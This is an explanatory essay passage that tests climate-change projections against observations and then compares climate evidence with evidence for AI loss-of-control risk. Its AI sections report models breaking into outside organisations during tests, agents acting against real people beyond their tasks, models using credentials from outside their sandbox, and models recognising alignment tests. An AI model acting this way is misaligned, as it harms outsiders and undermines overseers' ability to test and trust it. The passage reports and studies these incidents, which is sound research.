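To keep wrong guesses about emissions from counting against the physics, Hausfather and colleagues also worked out how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing. They took the slope of temperature against human-caused forcing and multiplied it by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

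implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

They then did the same for the real world. By this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The selection below includes the projections with the best and worst scores on temperature alone.

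| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, Scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is the same in both columns, so the rise from 10 consistent projections to 14 probably comes from wider error margins as well as better agreement. The margins are wider because nobody knows the real forcing exactly. Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored how slowly the oceans absorb heat, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors roughly cancelled. The geochemist Wallace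 Broecker, whose 1975 projection did well on both tests, later published a paper about climate predictions that are right for the wrong reasons.

Even so, Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models as a group had predicted too much or too little warming. The team was not fully independent, since one of its four members, Gavin Schmidt, worked at the NASA institute that produced several of the projections. But they published their data and code for anyone to check.

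### Why Hansen's middle scenario ran too warm

Critics most often cite the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to a US Senate committee in June 1988. Hansen and his colleagues had calculated three scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions grew fast enough that they "must eventually be on the high side of reality". Scenario C assumed more drastic cuts than most people had imagined. Hansen's team called Scenario B, which fell between the two, "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

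Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 percent. Much of the error came from its assumptions about emissions. Forcing grew 27 percent faster in the scenario than in reality, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments were already starting to phase out CFCs to protect the ozone layer.

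The emissions explain only part of the excess warming in Hansen's projection. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model was still about 21 percent too warm after correcting for its 27 percent excess in forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27). Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, towards the top of Charney's range. The remaining gap is within the error margins, so Hausfather and colleagues count the projection as consistent, but a careful defender of Hansen would say that he was right about the direction and roughly right about the size.

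Both sides have claimed more than that. Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue used the excess warming in Hansen's projections against him in the Wall Street Journal in 2018. Hansen told the Guardian the same year that the world was "smack on" Scenario B, although temperatures had not matched that scenario. *Is a 1989 ‘U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked’ Article* (LaCapria, 2019) repeats his remark.

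All these tests cover only the average temperature of the Earth's surface. They strongly support the claim that climate scientists were right about warming, but they do not test forecasts of crop failures, migration or deaths, which depend on how people respond as well as on the physics.

### Where the temperature stands

The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at about 1.43°C above the 1850–1900 average. The 11 years from 2015 to 2025 were the hottest on record. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) attributes 1.37°C of warming to human activity and puts the current rate at 0.27°C a decade, equal to the highest in the instrumental record. It explains this rate by record greenhouse gas emissions and a fall in the air pollution that had been masking part of their effect.

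Late 2026 was much hotter again. Baddour (2026) reported in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* that November brought the first full week above 2°C. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, put the whole month at 2.05°C, making it the first of the 1,043 months since the start of 1940 to reach 2°C. The previous record was 1.77°C, set in December 2023.

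November's figure includes the effect of a record El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the old projections were too high or too low. The world also has not passed the 2°C limit in the Paris Agreement, which refers to warming averaged over decades. Neither one hot month nor one cold winter is enough to prove or refute a projection.

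### Who predicts an apocalypse

The false-alarm argument relies on a different kind of prediction. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. They point out that such forecasts have no track record and that people only ever observe them failing, because if one came true, there might be nobody left to assess it.

Rode and Fischbeck's most useful finding is that scientists mentioned uncertainty in these forecasts far more often than non-scientists did, and that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. They also criticise scientists who want to appear unanimous, because this can make the danger seem graver while damaging the scientists' credibility.

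A list of failed predictions compiled from old headlines will therefore overrepresent forecasters who had no doubts relative to those who gave a range. It also leaves out the total number of forecasts made, so it can't give a failure rate. Rode and Fischbeck chose forecasts because they were catastrophic, so even if all of them had failed, that would not show how often climate forecasts in general go wrong. Measuring that requires a sample chosen without regard to how alarming the forecasts were, such as the 17 projections.

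### Nations lost by 2000

One of the most widely shared failed predictions dates from June 1989. Spielmann (1989), in *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked*, reported for the Associated Press that Noel Brown, director of the New York office of the UN Environment Programme, said rising seas could wipe entire nations off the face of the Earth "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000".

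The sentence in the story gives 2000 as the deadline for reversing the warming trend and gives no date for the nations' disappearance, but people who share it usually read it as a forecast that the nations would be gone by 2000. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) traced the details to papers for a UN conference on sea level, which calculated how much land a rise of one or two metres would flood. None of those papers predicted such a rise anywhere near 2000.

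The IPCC's first report, published the following year, projected a rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 under high emissions, with a range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres. Brown's "up to three feet" is about 0.9 metres, which falls inside that range. The IPCC's 2013 estimate for high emissions was similar, at 0.74 metres. The scientists' view was therefore stable, but a real test of it requires observing how much the sea rises.

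Two of Brown's other claims did include dates, and they have held up worse. He said governments had a ten-year window to solve the greenhouse effect "before it goes beyond human control". Snopes found no such window in the scientific papers. The claim was also wrong, because future warming still depends heavily on future emissions, decades after the window was supposed to close.

Brown also said the "most conservative scientific estimate" was 1 to 7 degrees of warming over the next 30 years. He must have meant Fahrenheit, since he compared it with the 9 degrees of warming since the last ice age. The World Economic Forum's figure of 0.66°C over 40 years is about 1.2°F, so the actual warming was near the bottom of his range. The top of that range, nearly 4°C, is more than twice all the warming since the 19th century. LaCapria concluded that it was inaccurate to suggest Brown's predictions had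 not come true, which is too generous.

Critics who cite this story are right that it involved exaggeration, but they usually quote the wrong sentence as proof. The exaggeration also came from an interview with an official who was not a climate scientist, at a time when scientists were publishing much more careful numbers.

### The ice-free Arctic

The Arctic predictions are better evidence for the false-alarm argument, because some of them had clear dates and at least one came from a specialist. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, former US vice-president Al Gore said there was a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be completely free of ice during some summer months within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to Wieslaw Maslowski, a sea-ice modeller. Maslowski told The Times that he did not know how Gore had arrived at it and would not give such an exact probability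 himself.

The seven years ended in 2016. That September, at its smallest extent of the year, the ice still covered about 4 million square kilometres. A 75 percent forecast has a one in four chance of being wrong, so a single miss does not refute it. But the scientist whose work Gore cited had disowned the number within days of Gore using it.

In 2012, after Arctic sea ice reached a record low, Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice physicist at Cambridge, told the Guardian that the summer ice would probably be gone by 2015 or 2016. It was not, and his error is harder to excuse because he was speaking about his own subject.

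Most of Wadhams's colleagues disagreed with him. In 2007 the IPCC reported that late-summer ice almost disappeared in some projections, but only in the later part of the 21st century. The ice then shrank faster than most models had projected, and by 2021 the IPCC thought it likely that the Arctic would be practically ice-free (less than 1 million square kilometres of ice) in at least one September before 2050. Mainstream projections had therefore underestimated the melting, but a reader who knows only the best-known dated predictions, Gore's and Wadhams's, which were too extreme, would guess that the science had exaggerated it.

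### The ice age of the 1970s

Between 1965 and 1979, more scientific papers pointed to warming than to cooling. This contradicts a common variant of the false-alarm argument, which says that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming and then switched to warming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) surveyed the literature from those years for papers about climate change over the coming decades or century. It found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. By 1983, the warming papers had been cited 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

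Peterson and colleagues used broad categories. They counted a paper as a warming paper even if it only calculated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide and made no forecast, and they counted papers on the cooling effect of industrial haze as cooling papers in the same way. They also admit that other researchers could not reproduce their whole search electronically, because they had followed up references by hand. Even with these problems, they would probably have found far more than seven cooling papers if there had been a consensus on cooling.

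The story has some basis. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and scientists did not yet know how to weigh the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles from smoke and industry) against the warming effect of carbon dioxide. In 1971 the NASA scientists Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much aerosol in the air could be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics soon found that Rasool and Schneider had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Their paper is the one people cite most to show that scientists used to predict an ice age. Its projection has the lowest score of the 17 in the table above, and it erred by projecting too little warming.

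Much of the alarm about cooling was in the press. *Newsweek*'s 1975 article "The Cooling World" named four scientists, none of whom offered a forecast. US Senator James Inhofe relied on the article in a 2003 speech. The *New York Times* ran one headline in 1975 about a possible major cooling and another about a warming trend. A 1976 book, *The Cooling*, warned that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. Reid Bryson, a leading advocate of the cooling theory, wrote in the book's preface that there were very few pages he could accept as a scientist without questioning their accuracy or balance.

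Later writers made the story seem stronger by cutting quotations. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board, a US government advisory body, as saying that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next glacial age. Peterson and colleagues show that he left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board said that human interference might already have set the climate on a different path.

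### Twelve years, and the cliff at 1.5°C

The best-known deadline grew out of a temperature target. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, a figure that small island states had pressed for. At the governments' request, the IPCC studied what the lower limit would involve. It reported in October 2018 that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

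An emissions cut due by 2030 became a date for the end of the world as people repeated the claim and dropped a condition each time. The Guardian reported in a 2018 headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told an audience that young people felt "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said that only someone with no social intelligence would take this literally, but many people did, including some who agreed with her.

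The IPCC's report itself described harm that increases gradually with warming. It projected that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. Either loss would be terrible, but reefs do not change suddenly at exactly 1.5°C. Some tipping points may lie near that temperature, but scientists know their thresholds only roughly, and governments did not base the 1.5°C target on a known tipping point there.

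The latest carbon budgets also rise gradually with the temperature limit. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming below a given level. The annual summary from the Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) project puts the budget for 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about three years of current emissions. Health Policy Watch, which covered the launch, reports that this budget gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The budgets for 1.6°C and 1.7°C would last roughly eight and twelve years, so each additional tenth of a degree takes about four or five years at the current rate. If warming passes 1.5°C, keeping it below 1.6°C is the next goal worth pursuing.

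Climate scientists objected to the deadline early on. In 2019 Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped write the 2018 report, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He wrote that bad things were already happening, that every half degree mattered, and that the IPCC had drawn no boundary at 1.5°C. The same year, in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (*Nature Climate Change*), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues urged the IPCC to challenge the idea of a deadline openly instead of leaving others to interpret its report.

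The deadline was somewhat useful, since a target without a date is easy to put off. But once the date has passed, people who believed it was a point of no return may conclude that it is too late, and doubters that there was never a problem, which gives both groups a bad reason to stop trying.

### How far governments acted

The word "ignored" in the ignored-warning argument is too strong. The White House had asked for the Charney report, and governments set up the IPCC the year Hansen testified. In December 1989, six months after Brown's interview, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to draft a convention to protect the climate (*Global warming ignites Assembly action; Brazil will host 1992 conference*). The UN then had 159 member states. Governments adopted that convention in 1992. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries, in 1997 and the Paris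 Agreement in 2015.

Treaties are only promises, but some practical progress followed them. The unit cost of solar power fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Governments helped by subsidising solar panels when they were expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to build more of them and learn to make them cheaply.

Projected warming has also come down. *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, which Pielke wrote about a 2022 dispute, compares an upper estimate of 3.9°C, based on 2015 data, with one of 2.9°C, based on 2021 data. Pielke, a policy scholar who has long criticised the use of extreme scenarios, put the world on course for 2 to 3°C by 2100 under the policies of the time. That would miss the Paris targets, he wrote, "but nor is it the apocalypse". Some of the fall probably reflects policy and cheaper clean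 energy, and some reflects earlier analysts' overestimates of coal use. Because the lower figure comes mostly from changing the emissions used in the calculation, it does not show that the earlier warnings were wrong about the physics.

Emissions still kept rising. Forster estimates that greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record high over 2015–2024, equivalent to 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from 334 parts per million in the year of the Charney report to well over 400. Fossil fuel companies contributed to this, including Exxon, whose own scientists had made similar projections.

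The premise would be accurate if it said that governments heard the warning early, responded with treaties and subsidies, and did much less than the scientists' calculations called for. That history supports a complaint about delay, but not the claim that the world refused to listen. Forster finds evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing, but the temperature will keep rising until net emissions are close to zero.

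## What can be measured in each case

Warnings about climate change and warnings about AI both describe a cause that produces an intermediate change, which then does harm. Researchers measure each stage separately, and good data on the cause can't replace data on the harm. For AI, the harm compared here is loss of control, the subject of most extinction warnings.

| Link | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
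|---|---|---|
| Cause | Carbon dioxide in the air (continuous readings since 1958) | Capability (test tasks and prediction scores) |
| Intermediate change | Global temperature (estimates back to 1850) | Dangerous behaviour (incidents and staged tests) |
| Harm | Deaths, damage and lost species (partial counts) | No case so far |

### Carbon dioxide, temperature and attribution

In March 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from any large city. His instrument shone infrared light through a sample of air and measured how much the carbon dioxide absorbed. Keeling checked his readings against bottled gas of known concentration. The annual average was about 316 parts per million in 1959 and about 425 in 2024. Other stations, including one at the South Pole, show the same rise. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice extend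 the record back 800,000 years, and before the industrial era the level never went much above 300.

The chemistry of the extra carbon dioxide in the air shows where it came from, which readings of its concentration alone don't. Fossil fuels are so old that their carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, has decayed away. Burning them therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Chemists had detected this dilution by the mid-1950s.

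The temperature record is messier, because people took most of the early readings for other purposes and their instruments changed. Researchers convert each reading into a difference from the local average, then average those differences over the globe by area. They also correct for known errors, such as those introduced when ships switched from measuring seawater temperature in buckets on deck to measuring it at engine intakes. Several groups do this work separately. One of them, Berkeley Earth, was led by a physicist who had doubted the older records, and in 2011 it reported much the same warming as those records showed.

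A thermometer can't show why the temperature rose. For that, researchers use climate models to calculate the pattern each possible cause would leave across regions, seasons and heights in the atmosphere. They then look for the mixture that best fits the measurements:

observed change = a × (greenhouse gas pattern) + b × (pattern of other human causes) + c × (natural pattern) + random variation

If the plausible range for a excludes zero, researchers have detected the effect of greenhouse gases. If the range includes 1, the size of the effect also agrees with the models. Temperature changes at different heights are especially useful for identifying the cause. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at every level, while extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper. The upper atmosphere has cooled. The IPCC's 2021 report put human-caused warming by 2010–2019 at 0.8 to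 1.3°C, and the contribution of the sun and volcanoes at -0.1 to 0.1°C.

Researchers measure climate harm less reliably. To count deaths from heat, they have to estimate how many people would have died anyway, and the cost of a flood depends on what people had built in its path. But climate change causes small harms as well as large ones, so researchers can at least start counting before the worst occurs.

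### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the AI system six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

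chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. Even on the measured tasks, success is uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

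In 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports having expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the interval was wide because the test contained few very long tasks and the best systems could do most of what it contained. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

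In November, METR published new results on longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a horizon of about one working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times used in these results are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state, in the full title of their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

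The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) had earlier corrected a modelling mistake, which alone cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

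The horizon is also a poor guide to work that nobody can score automatically. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, none of the results was good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to read a horizon of "a week" as a week of an employee's job, but it doesn't refute METR's measurements, which are of a different kind of task.

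### OpenAI's loss record

A second measure of capability became public in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss is a score for its mistakes:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next piece)

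A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score 0.69. Perplexity is the same score without the logarithm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes the logarithmic score as a basis for safety standards that companies could share.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before that date and has fallen by about 14 percent a year since.

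The change in slope is large, but people disagree about what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up in a few months, which would make the steep slope temporary. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. The blogger thezvi doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. Broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that perplexity and the capability measures diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output.

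The loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own record in reply and pointed out that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different text and divide it up differently, whereas carbon dioxide readings in parts per million can be compared directly between Hawaii and the South Pole.

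### Is METR's graph scarier than Gore's?

Bregman calls the METR graph "even scarier" than the carbon dioxide graph that Al Gore showed in the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, because the METR line is far steeper. He gives horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, and says the horizon doubles every three months. His figures for 2022 to 2025 imply a doubling every 3.8 months, so his stated rate is slightly too fast but roughly right. He doesn't mention that the horizons are measured at a 50 percent success rate, or that the 12-hour figure has a very wide margin of error.

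The larger problem is that nobody has a figure for how much danger a given rise in time horizon brings. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a third in about seven weeks. Carbon dioxide rose by about the same proportion between 1959 and 2024, but scientists can convert that rise into warming, which people care about. At 3°C per doubling, it eventually brings about 1.3°C.

Gore's graph showed carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together through the ice ages. The two lines don't prove that carbon dioxide caused all the warming, since warming often began first and the gas then amplified it. METR's graph tracks only AI capability, which corresponds to carbon dioxide in the analogy, and has no line for harm. It doesn't cover the other two conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, which are a tendency to undermine human control and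 the opportunity to do so.

Even as a measure of the cause, METR's graph has a weakness that carbon dioxide readings lack. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale like degrees Celsius where every unit is the same size. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found evidence of this in results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

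A narrower version of Bregman's point still holds. If capability turns out to be dangerous, a measure that doubles several times a year leaves much less time to respond than one that rises by about half a percent a year. That speed is a reason to look for the danger quickly, but it doesn't show how much danger there is.

### Behaviour outside the task

The AI counterpart of the temperature record would be a record of how often AI systems do dangerous things nobody asked them to do. In 2026, accidents gave researchers some evidence of this. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three outside organisations during testing. Anthropic disclosed this days after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, and Meta reported a similar case in August. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models,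 describes its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents with internet access took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task, and AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its security.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined the four incidents it had disclosed by September. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It classed the behaviour as misaligned, but found no attempt to conceal it.

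These incidents show that current systems can cause real harm to outsiders while pursuing a task, which was only a prediction until recently, but they don't show how often this happens. AISI's incident came from a small number of runs, and nobody can calculate a rate without the total number of comparable runs across the industry. A rise in reported incidents could mean worse models, more testing or more honest reporting. Climate scientists would have the same problem if they had to estimate the global temperature from news stories about heatwaves. The causes are also hard to separate, because in some cases people had removed safeguards or misconfigured the test.

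Staged tests measure how often AI models behave in a certain way. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to isolate a system) and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results.

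| Model | Scenarios with improper access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between the two lowest figures is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39 percent is large. Capability was rising over the same months. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. So this kind of misbehaviour fell as capability rose, and nobody could have predicted the fall from the capability trend alone. Experiments like this also give AI researchers an advantage over climate scientists. They can run the same model hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, while climate scientists have only one Earth.

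### When the system recognises the test

The low rates are reassuring only if the models behave the same way when they are not being tested. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

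Given the 96 percent figure, the model may have behaved well in those tests because it usually does or because it suspected a test, and the tests alone can't show which. The figure doesn't prove that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model can consider that something may be a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without acting differently.

Other developers' models have the same tendency. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. For the METR research note *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake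 or the task looked like a trap.

Climate science does not have this problem. Its instruments have faults, but the climate does not behave differently when it is being measured, so researchers can estimate the faults and correct for them. A closer parallel is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in the company's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Independent researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor systems in ordinary use, which AISI's testing indicates is also getting harder.

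### What Anthropic's evidence could rule out

METR has examined how much this evidence supports more closely than most outsiders have. In October 2026 it published a review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the public version left out, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

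Under METR's reasoning, the capability graph has a use that Bregman doesn't mention. If the risk seems low mainly because models can't yet do certain things, that reason weakens as they improve, and the time horizon is a rough guide to how fast. It is becoming harder to tell when the reason no longer holds. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in the spring and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

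Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still can't check the conclusions, whereas anyone with a suitable instrument can check Keeling's results by measuring a sample of air.

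### How many data points

In an online debate about whether AI skeptics should be called "deniers", one commenter who accepted that AI risk was real argued that the evidence was too thin to call doubters irrational. The commenter estimated that there were trillions of data points or more for climate change, and perhaps 100 for AI risk.

The comparison is broadly right, but counting data points is a poor way to make it. A single METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, so AI researchers have far more than 100 data points about capability. The trillion temperature readings all come from the same planet, so they are not independent tests of the theory. It matters more which link in the causal chain the data describe. Climate scientists have long records of the cause and the intermediate change, and a partial record of the harm. AI researchers have plenty of data on capability, a few incidents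 and some ambiguous test results on behaviour, and no data on loss of control.

Someone who takes the AI warnings seriously can reply that the early climate warnings also came before a clear signal. In 1990, eleven years after the Charney panel's warning, the IPCC still expected that unequivocally detecting the stronger greenhouse effect would take another decade or more. It first reported in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. Anyone who refused to worry until the temperature record was conclusive would have waited at least 16 years after the Charney panel's warning, which proved right.

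The reply shows that the lack of a signal doesn't rule out a danger, but it doesn't show that today's AI warnings are as well supported as the Charney report of 1979. By then scientists had 21 years of readings from Mauna Loa, and laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat went back to John Tyndall in 1859. They could calculate roughly how much warming to expect before they could detect it. AI researchers have a rougher record of the cause and no measured quantity that connects it to the harm.

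## Whether a tested model links cause to harm

Climate scientists can work out how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will eventually cause, and the central calculation is short enough to do by hand. AI researchers have no equivalent equation for working out the chance of disaster from an AI system's capability, though they have built several substitutes. A fair comparison starts with how far the climate calculation goes.

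### From doubled carbon dioxide to 3°C

Carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so extra gas does most of its work at the edges of those bands. Each doubling therefore adds about the same forcing, and the standard formula uses a logarithm:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

For a doubling, this is 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, gives an uncertainty of about 10 percent, which comes partly from assumptions about clouds. It compares the effect to that of a sun 2 percent brighter. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues), in the IPCC's 2021 report, also counts some quick adjustments in the atmosphere and gets 3.93, give or take 0.47.

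The Earth gets rid of the extra energy by warming, because warmer objects radiate more heat. Each degree of warming makes it lose about 3.22 more watts per square metre, so dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives the warming needed, which is 1.2°C. The older forcing figure gives 1.15°C. This is the warming before feedbacks, which are changes that warming causes and that then increase or reduce it. People who want to play down the problem sometimes quote this figure alone. A scientist writing for Climate Feedback, a site that checks media claims, calls the figure irrelevant to the real Earth, where the feedbacks are strong.

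The IPCC's estimates of the feedbacks are below, in watts per square metre per degree of warming. Negative feedbacks limit the warming and positive ones add to it.

| Effect | Central estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| More heat radiated to space | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 |
| Water vapour, and temperature change with height | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Less ice and snow to reflect sunlight | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
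| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 |
| Vegetation, chemistry and other effects | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 |
| Total | −1.16 | −1.81 to −0.51 |

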